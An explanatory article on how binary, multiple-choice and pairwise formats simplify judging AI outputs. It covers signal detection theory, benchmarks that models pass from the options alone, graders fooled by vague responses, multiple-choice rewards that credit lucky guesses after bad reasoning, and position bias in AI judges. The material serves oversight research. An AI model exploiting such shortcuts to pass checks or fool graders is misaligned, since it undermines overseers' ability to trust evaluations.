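# How binary and multiple-choice answer formats simplify the problem of judging AI outputs

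## What a judge has to decide, and what fixed options remove

In a fixed-option format, the answer must come from a short list, such as yes or no, or A to D. Schools have set tests of this kind for about a century, and AI researchers adopted the format to measure what language models know. They also use it to study supervision, the problem of telling whether an AI system's output is right when the system may know more than whoever is checking it. In these studies, the judge is the person, model or program that decides whether an output is right or which output is better.

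Fixed options are common in this research. Benchmarks, the standard exams for language models, often offer four or ten answers to each question. Automated judges read two chatbot replies and name the better one. In debate experiments, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Other experiments train a strong model on yes-or-no labels from a weaker one, or fit a small classifier (a probe) to a model's internal activations to sort true statements from false ones. Fixed options make all these results easy to score, but they also remove part of the judge's work, and a judge who does well with them may do much worse without them.

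### One question, four tasks

Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet in the solar system, turning once in just under ten hours. To test whether someone knows this, an examiner can ask for a written answer, ask whether "Saturn" is right, offer a choice between Jupiter and Venus, or offer a list of Jupiter, Saturn, Earth and Venus. Someone who knows only that Venus turns very slowly will choose correctly between Jupiter and Venus without knowing anything about Jupiter, but will still have three candidates left on the list of four. Rejecting "Saturn" when it is the only planet named is harder than it looks, because Saturn turns in about ten and a half hours and the person has to know of a faster planet that the examiner never mentioned.

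Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe these differences using sets. For a question Q, let A_Q be the set of all correct answers. In the example, A_Q contains "Jupiter" as well as "the largest planet" and "the fifth one from the Sun". A freely written response is right if it belongs to A_Q, but free text is hard to grade because nobody can write down the whole set.

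Generation means producing a member of A_Q from the question alone. Verification means deciding whether a given response belongs to A_Q. Discrimination means picking the only member of A_Q from a list that also contains one or more wrong answers, called distractors. In answer matching, the grader receives the question, the response and a reference answer already known to be right, and decides whether the response means the same as the reference.

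When a model generates an answer and no reference exists, the judge must verify it, which requires knowing whether any given answer belongs to A_Q, even one nobody foresaw. A reference answer removes most of that burden. The judge then only needs to recognize that "the largest planet" and "Jupiter" are the same answer, and recent language models come close to human graders at this. Discrimination can reduce the judge's work in two ways, depending on who picks the answer. In a benchmark, the model under test picks a letter, and the judge is a program that compares the letter with an answer key and needs no knowledge of the subject. In a debate or a comparison of two replies, the judge picks. It has to rank the listed answers, but it doesn't need to know how good any of them is on its own.

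Chandak and colleagues point out that a perfect verifier can always discriminate, by checking each listed answer and outputting the one it accepts. The reverse isn't true, because a perfect discriminator assumes that one of the listed answers is right and has no way to report that all of them are wrong. Ordinary AI output comes with no guarantee that any candidate is right. For example, two drafts of a computer program can both be broken, and a judge trained or tested only on choosing the better draft has had no practice in rejecting both.

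It is harder to say how verification compares with generation, and much of the hope for supervising strong AI systems rests on verification being easier. If a question has a single correct answer, a perfect generator can verify a proposed answer by producing its own and comparing the two. Using a verifier to generate an answer may take far longer, because it means trying strings until the verifier accepts one. If S is the set of all possible strings, random trying takes |S|/|A_Q| attempts on average. That number is enormous when correct answers are rare, but it can be small when they are common, and then generation may be the easier task. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that differ in structure by giving one of them an extra line, but deciding whether two large, tangled networks differ can be hard.

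Verification can also be easier than matching. If the task is to draw a network that contains a closed loop, a judge can look for the loop directly. Comparing the drawing with one reference network would take more work and would wrongly reject other good answers. The order of difficulty therefore depends on the question, except that discrimination is never harder than verification. Most fixed-option experiments ask the judge to discriminate.

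### Chance and luck

A judge who guesses blindly among k equally likely options gets 1/k of the questions right on average, or 50% with two options, 25% with four, and 10% with ten. A raw score means little unless it is compared with this chance baseline.

Testers often go a step further and correct for guessing. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share t of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If c is the chance baseline, the expected score is p = t + (1 − t)c, and solving for t gives

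t = (p − c)/(1 − c).

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 76% on two-option questions into 52%. Vision researchers use the same formula. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of how neighbouring letters make a letter hard to read, gives the usual justification that guessing is independent of perception. The study applies the formula even though it acknowledges that the reasoning behind the corrected, or "true", hit rate suits yes-or-no tasks and not identification tasks like its own.

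The baseline is only an average. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020) complain in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* that most publications on hearing tests treat 1/k as if every guesser scored exactly that. The number of lucky hits in n questions follows a binomial distribution, and the share of hits has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/n). On a test of 20 four-option questions, a guesser averages five right but gets exactly five only about one time in five.

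For 100 two-option questions, the standard deviation of scores from random guessing is 5 percentage points. Guessing would produce a score of 57% or more about 10% of the time, even though 57% looks like a modest success and the correction for guessing would turn it into knowledge of 14% of the answers. The probability drops below the customary 5% only for scores of 59% or more. With 1,000 questions the standard deviation shrinks to 1.6 points, and 57% is then far too high to explain by luck. Many experiments with human judges are closer in size to 100 questions than to 1,000.

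Scores well below the baseline are also informative. Steffens and colleagues use them to catch patients who feign deafness, since a person who hears nothing should score near chance, and getting far fewer right requires some knowledge of which answers to avoid. Similarly, a judge of AI outputs who guessed on 100 two-option questions would score 35 or lower less than once in 500 tests. If a judge does score that low, something, perhaps a persuasive wrong argument, is leading the judge to wrong answers.

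### A judge with imperfect evidence

The correction for guessing assumes that a judge either knows an answer or has no idea. In most judging, though, an answer looks fairly plausible, or slightly off, and the judge has to act on that impression. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, models this situation. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list uses that range from faint tones and remembered words to juries, X-rays and factory inspection.

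The model represents how right an answer looks to the judge as a number on a scale. The number is noisy, so right answers do not always look better than wrong ones, but on average they do. The judge's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the gap between the average for right answers and the average for wrong ones, measured in standard deviations of the noise. When d′ is 0, the judge cannot tell right from wrong.

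To give a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer, the judge also needs a criterion, a level above which an answer passes. The hit rate H is the share of right answers that pass, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that pass. A low criterion passes nearly all right answers along with many wrong ones, and raising it lowers both rates. If the distributions are normal with equal spread, d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

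When a judge has d′ = 1, the average evidence for right answers is one standard deviation above the average for wrong ones. If half the answers are right, the judge does best by setting the criterion midway between the two averages, half a standard deviation from each. The judge is then correct with probability Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

Suppose the judge instead sees a right and a wrong answer side by side and is told that exactly one is right. The judge needs no criterion and can pick the answer that looks better. The difference between two independent impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the judge is correct with probability Φ(d′/√2), or about 76% when d′ = 1. The gain comes from having a second answer to compare and knowing that exactly one is right, since the judge knows no more about the subject than before.

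With more options the raw score falls, since each extra wrong answer is another chance for something false to look good. The right answer has to beat all of its k − 1 rivals at once, which happens with probability

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the bell curve itself and the integral runs over all values of x. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d′ for M-alternative forced choice*, tabulated the values of d′ that go with each score. Read backwards, their table gives a judge with d′ = 1 about 55% with four options and 34% with ten.

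| Format | Chance baseline | Accuracy at d′ = 1 | After correction for guessing | d′ needed for 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, yes or no | 50% | 69% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Two answers side by side | 50% | 76% | 52% | 0.95 |
| Four answers | 25% | 55% | 40% | 1.68 |
| Ten answers | 10% | 34% | 27% | 2.26 |

The fourth column shows a problem with comparing scores across formats. Every entry describes the same judge with the same level of evidence, so the entries would agree if the correction removed the effect of the format. But the judge appears to know half the answers when there are two options and about a quarter when there are ten. The yes-or-no and two-option entries differ even though both formats have a chance baseline of 50%, so no correction based on chance alone could make them equal.

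The fault lies in assuming that people either know an answer or guess. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, examined a brain-imaging experiment that had subtracted lucky guesses on this assumption. Their simulations showed that the subtraction removed only part of the performance difference it was meant to remove. They also explain why psychologists mostly abandoned the assumption. If people either perceived a thing or guessed, plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate as the criterion moves would give a straight line. In experiments on vision, hearing and memory, the plot is nearly always curved, as signal detection theory predicts.

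*ASTEROID*, a paper on a tablet-based clinical test of depth perception, had to convert its results before comparing them with those of an older test. Both tests defined a patient's threshold as the signal needed for 75% correct, but the new test offered four alternatives and the old one offered two. Reaching 75% takes more signal with four alternatives than with two. The last column of the table shows the required d′ rising from 0.95 to 1.68.

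The plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) interprets this area for medical tests as the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. In general, AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 being chance. It therefore measures accuracy on the two-option task. A judge with d′ = 1 has an AUROC of 0.76. When a paper reports that AUROC for a detector, it means the detector would pick correctly in 76% of side-by-side comparisons, which is a different measure from its accuracy when judging one output at a time with a fixed threshold.

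All of these figures depend on assumptions, some of which fail for AI judges. One that fails is the assumption that right and wrong answers produce impressions with the same spread. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three language models over 168,000 trials of telling correct from incorrect answers and found unequal spreads in all three. If the spreads were equal, the ROC curve would have a slope of 1 after both axes were converted to standard deviations. Models trained to follow instructions had slopes between 0.52 and 0.63, further from 1 than the roughly 0.80 typical of human recognition memory. When spreads are unequal, AUROC still equals two-option accuracy, but the 69% figure for yes-or-no verdicts no longer holds and d′ is no longer independent of the criterion.

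The calculation also assumes an unbiased judge. If the d′ = 1 judge moves its criterion one standard deviation towards acceptance, its accuracy on single answers drops from 69% to 62%, even though its ability to tell answers apart is unchanged. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually their criterion has moved and their eyesight is as good as before, so remedies aimed at eyesight would fail. Side-by-side choices avoid this bias but allow another, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first.

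The last assumption is independence, and real tests probably depart from the model in both directions. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, start from a general formula in which every wrong option has its own distribution, and get the usual one by assuming that all wrong options are equally tempting. Test writers don't supply such options; one distractor may be absurd and another nearly right. Impressions of two answers to the same question can also rise and fall together, for instance when the judge is inclined to believe anything said about astronomy, and this shared error cancels in a comparison. If the correlation between the two impressions is 0.5, the d′ = 1 judge is right 84% of the time when comparing answers side by side and still 69% of the time on single answers. The gap between 76% and 69% is therefore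 an illustration, and the gap in a given experiment could be wider or narrower.

### What label balance hides

Experimenters choose how many of their examples are right and how many are wrong. The label balance is the share of examples whose correct label is "yes" or "correct", and a dataset is balanced when that share is half. Balance is convenient because it stops a judge from scoring well by always giving the same verdict, but nobody arranges it outside the laboratory.

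Suppose a judge that screens an AI system's outputs correctly classifies 80% of the bad ones and 80% of the good ones. On a test where half the outputs are bad, 80% of the outputs it flags are bad. If only 1% of outputs are bad, then 10,000 outputs include 100 bad ones, of which the judge flags 80, and 9,900 good ones, of which it flags 1,980. About 4% of the 2,060 flagged outputs are bad. The judge is still 80% accurate, but a judge that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

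The manual for MedCalc, a statistics program, likewise notes that how common a disease is strongly affects what a positive test result means but does not affect the ROC curve. AUROC therefore does not reveal the problem with the judge in the example, which has a respectable AUROC of 0.88 under the equal-spread assumptions.

A stricter criterion helps somewhat. If the judge settles for catching half the bad outputs, it wrongly flags under 5% of good outputs, and about one alarm in ten is true. For half the alarms to be true while the judge still catches 80 of the 100 bad outputs, d′ would have to be about 3.2, which means picking the better output in about 99% of side-by-side comparisons.

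A recent result is only partly reassuring about whether AI judges adjust their criterion sensibly. *Represented but misread* (2026) had language models judge whether texts were AI-written, and raised the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. In 48 of 72 comparisons the criterion moved, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. Sensitivity changed little on average, by 0.14 in d′, and in no consistent direction. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a test using one prompt and balanced examples is weak evidence of where the same model will set its criterion when bad outputs are rare and the prompt is different.

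### Why experimenters use fixed options anyway

Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to marking essays, according to Chandak and colleagues, who add that he later warned against reducing learning to the search for shortcuts. The format has the same advantages for judging AI outputs. A program can mark a million answers in moments and will mark them the same way next year. Two laboratories that use the same questions and answer key can compare their results without adjusting for how strict their graders were. Research on supervision also needs questions with known answers, so that experimenters can check whether a judge was right, and multiple-choice questions with an answer key meet that need.

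A judge that chooses among several answers, instead of passing a verdict on one, needs no criterion for accepting an answer, so the result measures what the judge can tell apart and not how cautious it is. *Two choices good, four choices better*, a study of depth perception in children, gives this as the reason such tasks are among the most widely used in perception research. It also found four options more efficient than two, which matters when the subject is a restless child or an expensive human expert.

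Not every experiment can drop the answer options. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without them ("Which of the following is correct?"). When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single correct answer, they lost more than half, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. Answer matching is of little use for translations, summaries or proofs, where good answers vary too much for one reference to cover. A language model that grades free text can also be manipulated, for example by a response vague enough to match almost anything. Because a letter either matches the key or doesn't, Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside free-answer scores for now, although they want the field to move to free answers.

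## Multiple-choice tests that models pass without seeing the question

A multiple-choice score is evidence of knowledge only if the test-taker needed the question to find the answer. To check this, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model from Alibaba, to pick the right answer from the options alone. For each benchmark, they trained it on the official training set, or on a random half of the test set if there was none, and scored it on questions it had not trained on. Any accuracy above chance had to come from choice-only shortcuts, which are cues in the options that reveal the right answer without the question.

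| Benchmark | What it tests | Options | Chance baseline | Accuracy without the question | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Popular misconceptions | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | Likely endings to everyday scenes | 4 | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | A cleaned subset of HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
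| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level subjects | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |

The last column uses the correction from the previous section, which is only a rough guide when the number of options differs. On MMMU-Pro the model saw neither the question nor the image. MMLU is the hardest of the seven to pass without seeing the question, and many of its questions come from professionally written exams for human students.

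Some of the cues are easy to spot. One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy, and nine of its ten options are in joules per kelvin. The right answer is 0, with no unit. Another asks what bacterial cells lack, and the right answer lists six cell components while every other option lists three. Nobody knows most of the cues the model used, and a better classifier might find more, so the accuracies in the table are lower bounds on how well a model could do from the options alone. The accuracies also depend on training. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the MMLU-Pro options without fine-tuning it, the model scored 23%.

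### Why repairing the options did not help

TruthfulQA shows how such cues arise and how hard they are to remove. It was designed for freely written answers and included several versions of each right and wrong answer, so that graders had many examples to compare a response with. The multiple-choice version reused these answers, setting one right answer among four or five wrong ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other.

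Suppose the options are "You will catch a cold", "You will get ill", "You will come down with a chill" and "Nothing in particular happens", and only one can be right. The first three mean nearly the same thing, so if one were right, the others would be too. The answer must therefore be the fourth. A model can pick it without any medical knowledge and without seeing the question.

After outside researchers pointed this out, the benchmark's creators replaced the format. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain that each question now has one right answer and one wrong answer. They chose the wrong answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the right answer in length and format. They also defended the old scores, arguing that if the extra options had been giving answers away, capable models should have done better with them,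 but nearly all models did better on the two-option version. That argument is weaker than it looks because a blind guesser scores 50% on the new version and less than 25% on the old one, so a model that had been exploiting paraphrases could lose that advantage and still score higher.

The fine-tuned model still reached 83% with only two options, when neither could be the odd one out. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, traced part of this to style. They described each answer by six numbers, such as its word count, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains, and fitted a simple linear classifier to them. The classifier had no access to the answers' meaning, yet it classified 68.9% of them correctly, or 62.5% without the negation count. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones.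 The questions are about misconceptions, so the correct answer is often "No". Reducing the number of options did not remove this cue, and it made any remaining cue more useful because the right answer has to stand out from only one alternative.

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that most reinforced these cues. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, the six-number classifier's score falls to 52.2%, and models rank in nearly the same order as on the full set. This removes the six known cues, but the smaller set may contain others. The same audit found a much cruder cue in HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can recognize made-up answers. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a detector could do very well by measuring length.

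Adding options has not worked either. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU questions from four options to ten, using extra wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. This lowers a blind guesser's score from 25% to 10%, but the fine-tuned model's score rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. A likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the wrong answers but not the right ones, so any difference between its habits and the original writers' became a cue repeated across thousands of questions. Mixed authorship can't be the only cause, though, because the score was 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written the questions and all the options.

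Machine-written options can also be flawed. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to audit benchmarks against the rules educators follow when they write exams. It estimates that the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one right option from 10% to 22%. In one question about how much an element's atomic number changes, the answer is "zero", but GPT-4 Turbo's supposedly wrong options include "does not change".

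### Filtering against one model, testing with another

Another possible repair is to delete every question that a model can answer without seeing it. GoldenSwag came from work of this kind on HellaSwag. Without the question, models that are only prompted score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model scores higher, with 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

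Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested filtering on newer models, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and removed the question if the model chose the right answer at least five times, which would happen about 3% of the time by guessing. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. In November 2026 he added Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 49.3%.

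Most of the other models he tried scored close to chance. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2%, almost entirely because it answered "A" 92% of the time and "A" is right in 29% of these questions. To separate this kind of position bias from a real leak, Ovcharov calculated what each model would score from its favourite positions alone and subtracted that. This left Llama with half a percentage point and GPT-5.6 with 26.5 points.

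Models may pass without seeing the question because they have memorized the test, whose questions and answers have been online since July 2024. To check this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option per question and asked models to reproduce it, which nobody could do from knowledge of the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the material. But when it had to answer without seeing the question, it did no better on those items than on the rest.

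Style explains little here too, since always choosing the option with the most words scores only 30.1% on the full set. The options are complete statements of law, and a model that knows the law can often tell which one is true. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer, "perform minor everyday transactions", uses the wording of the civil code, while a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which no lawyer would write. Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, a set of law exams whose options only point back to statements in the question ("i and iii"). Without the question, even a strong model has nothing to recognize in such options, and blind accuracy was at chance.

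### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options and using answer matching, in which a grader compares a freely written answer with a known reference. To test how far each grading method can be trusted, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, without options. A rule-based program checked whether each answer was mathematically equal to the known one, and they compared other grading methods with these results, problem by problem. One of those methods was multiple choice, which counted a problem as correct if Qwen2.5-7B picked the right option in a multiple-choice version of it.

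Raw agreement would be a misleading measure. If a model answers 70% of problems correctly, a grader that passes everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Scott's π corrects for this:

π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), with P_e = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)².

P_o is the observed agreement, p and q are the shares of answers that the two graders mark correct, and P_e is the agreement expected if both graders marked answers correct at random, at the average of p and q. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the grader that passes everything, p is 0.7, q is 1 and P_e is 0.745, so π is about −0.18.

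| Grading method | Scott's π with the true verdict |
|---|---|
| Most probable option as a continuation of the question | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching answers to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching answers to a reference | 0.98 |

About 85% of the errors in multiple-choice scoring favoured the model, crediting it with problems it could not solve unaided. Judging each option separately is stricter, because the model must accept the right one and reject all the others. This method put the model's overall accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π of 0.43 means it often credited the wrong problems. A benchmark score can therefore look accurate even when the test is a poor record of which problems the model can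 solve.

The gap between 0.72 and 0.98 matters most for supervision, because the same model graded both times. Without a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 was a much worse grader than Qwen3-1.7B was with one, although DeepSeek-V3 has about 400 times as many parameters. On two other benchmarks, where people checked the grades, more than 80% of the errors by the strongest judges without a reference came from accepting wrong answers.

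One of these benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Removing the options lowered scores by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored 60% without them. The models were from mid-2025 and there are now much stronger ones, so the size of the drop is more useful than the 60%. The models' ranking also changed, which matters to anyone using a leaderboard to choose a model.

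The fall need not come from choice-only shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models write longer responses when they have options. A model typically solves the problem first and looks for its answer in the list. If the answer isn't there, it tries again or examines the options one by one. The list helps the model catch errors, and an ordinary user's question doesn't include one. The extra text also costs money, and having models answer freely and then matching their responses to a reference answer was usually no more expensive than multiple choice.

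Answer matching still works only for questions that stand alone and have a single known answer. In MMLU-Pro, an automatic filter passed about 5,500 of 12,000 questions, and Chandak and colleagues' two annotators accepted only 493 of the 800 they checked. Because the method needs a known answer, it can't help a supervisor judge a model's output on a question that nobody has answered.

### Whether models use the shortcuts

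A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when given it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share two options but have opposite answers. For example, "the sun" is right for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that uses only the options gives the same answer to both and scores 50%. To avoid writing new questions, they searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs in which each question's right answer was already a wrong option for the other. They collected 820 questions this way.

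If some models ranked high because of shortcuts, they should have dropped on this set. The twelve models kept nearly the same order. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.88 and 0.91 in two versions of the test, which means that only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed places. This is good evidence that no model relied on shortcuts much more than the others, but weaker evidence that none did, because shortcuts that helped every model equally would leave the order unchanged. The models tested were also open ones from 2023 and 2024, much weaker than those that do so well on Ovcharov's law questions.

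A second reply is that answering from the options alone can take real reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the options and read samples of the reasoning from three of the strongest. Some of it was shallow. One question was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, and its options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

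More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out what the question must have been. When a model guessed at the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC, a school science test, and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, the figures were 9% and 13%. Because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, the researchers ran three checks and treat the reasoning only as suggestive evidence.

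BenchMarker measures this distinction by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. Another model then judges whether the guess has the same meaning as the original. The tool reports a shortcut only when the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. For example, one item has the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Picking the can because it is the only drink counts as a shortcut, but inferring that the question is probably about recycling and answering that question does not. The model that compares the questions agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

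The problem is much smaller by this measure. On TruthfulQA, the three models together answer 83% of questions from the options alone, but the tool flags only 6% as shortcuts. (The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B also scores 83% on the two-option version, by coincidence.) The tool flags 12% on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Removing the flagged questions left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

The 6% is probably too reassuring. Many TruthfulQA options are full sentences that restate the question, so guessing the question is easy and is weak evidence of how the model chose between the answers. Some models may also remember the question, since the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA online. And the tool examines how strong models behave when prompted, but a prompted model may ignore cues that a model in training would learn to use. Namjoo and colleagues reached 68.9% using only six stylistic numbers that have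 nothing to do with any question.

Even a model that infers the question by good reasoning still picks its answer from a list that includes the right one. Its success is evidence of knowledge, but doesn't show that the model could have produced the answer itself.

### Multiple-choice questions as training rewards

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program compares the answer with a key, and training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely. Multiple-choice questions are attractive for this training because they are plentiful and a program can mark them without error, but the program marks only the answer. A guess among four options is correct a quarter of the time, and when it is, training reinforces the reasoning that came before it, even if that reasoning was bad.

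Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the probability of a right answer after wrong reasoning as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option anyway, for instance because the wrong ones are obviously absurd. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40% of attempts and always answers correctly when it does. If it otherwise guesses among four options, wrong reasoning earns a reward on 15% of all attempts, which is 27% of all the rewards given. With ten options the figure is 13%. Now suppose the wrong options are weak, with s = 0.6, and the model guesses only half the time. Bad reasoning then collects 39% of the rewards with four options and still 34% with ten. Extra options help against guessing and do little about weak ones.

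Many developers have avoided the format. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of more than 250,000 mathematics problems for this kind of training, whose answers had to be hard for a model to guess. The team's filters matched 117,018 multiple-choice questions in the source material, most of them from Chinese school exams, along with 5,375 yes-or-no and 949 true-or-false questions. The team rewrote 47,010 multiple-choice questions as open ones, which make up nearly a fifth of the finished set. According to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 also dropped multiple-choice questions or converted them to open ones. Nemotron-CrossThink, another training set, includes open versions of the suitable questions and leaves out those that make no sense without their options.

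Guo and colleagues object to this rewriting because it can change what a question means and throws away wrong options that experts designed around common mistakes. They trained two small models on MMLU-Pro questions cut down to two options and tested them on the ten-option version. With the weakest wrong option in each question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% and Qwen2-7B 39.9%. With the strongest, as judged by the model itself, they scored 53.2% and 47.0%. A wrong option picked at random did almost as well, at 52.4% and 46.7%, so the clearest lesson is to avoid weak options. Training on all ten original options did best, at 58.6% and 50.1%.

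These tests can't show whether the models learned to reason better. MMLU-Pro is also a fixed-option test, and a trained model can score 41% on it without seeing the question. Guo and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the difference grew between the number of options in training and the number in the test, and they suggest that the models had adapted to a particular number of options. A test with no options would be a better check on the models' reasoning.

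## Choosing the better of two responses

Even when a model answers freely, its judge can be limited to a few possible verdicts. To compare chatbots, or to train them on human preferences, developers usually show a judge two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The judge answers "A" or "B", or sometimes "tie".

A person or another language model judges which of two responses to a prompt is better, and each verdict is recorded as the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Developers use these records to rank chatbots or to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a single response and outputs a number. They use that number to pick the best of several drafts or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

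### How comparisons become scores

The usual link between verdicts and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r, and the probability that A beats B is the logistic function σ of the difference in scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3, it has a 95% chance. To train a reward model, developers adjust it to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

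Only the difference between the two scores matters, so anything that shifts both equally cancels out. The probability stays the same if a question is so hard that every response to it is poor, or if a strict judge marks everything down. Developers can therefore pool verdicts from harsh and lenient judges without working out how harsh each one is.

The drawback is that a comparison doesn't show whether either response is acceptable. Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, which was in 1989, and one response gives 1988 and the other 1961. Both are wrong. If 82% of judges prefer 1988, the gap between the scores is 1.5, but the scores could be 4 and 2.5 or −2.5 and −4, and the verdicts fit both pairs equally well. A correct response and a slightly clearer correct response could also be 1.5 apart. Anyone who wants to block wrong answers needs to know the score below which answers are wrong,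 and more comparisons between responses to the same prompt won't provide it.

Researchers therefore set the zero point by convention. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that the average response from the original chatbot scored 0. A positive score then means that a response is better than that average, but the response may still be wrong. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a true numerical score exists if we can observe only which response wins.

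### Which response came first

A judge's verdict can depend on the order of the responses. The order-swap test measures this by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and counting how often the verdicts conflict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports conflicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

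Some verdicts would change even if the order stayed the same, because language models' outputs are partly random. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge edited images, the judge qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order changed, but only 10.5% when it received the identical question again.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses arithmetic to separate randomness from position bias as causes of reversed verdicts. If a judge ignores order and picks A with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The judge Gemma reversed 78.8% of the time, so randomness can't be the whole explanation. If a judge instead ignores content and picks the first response with probability q, the reversal rate is q² + (1 − q)², and 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

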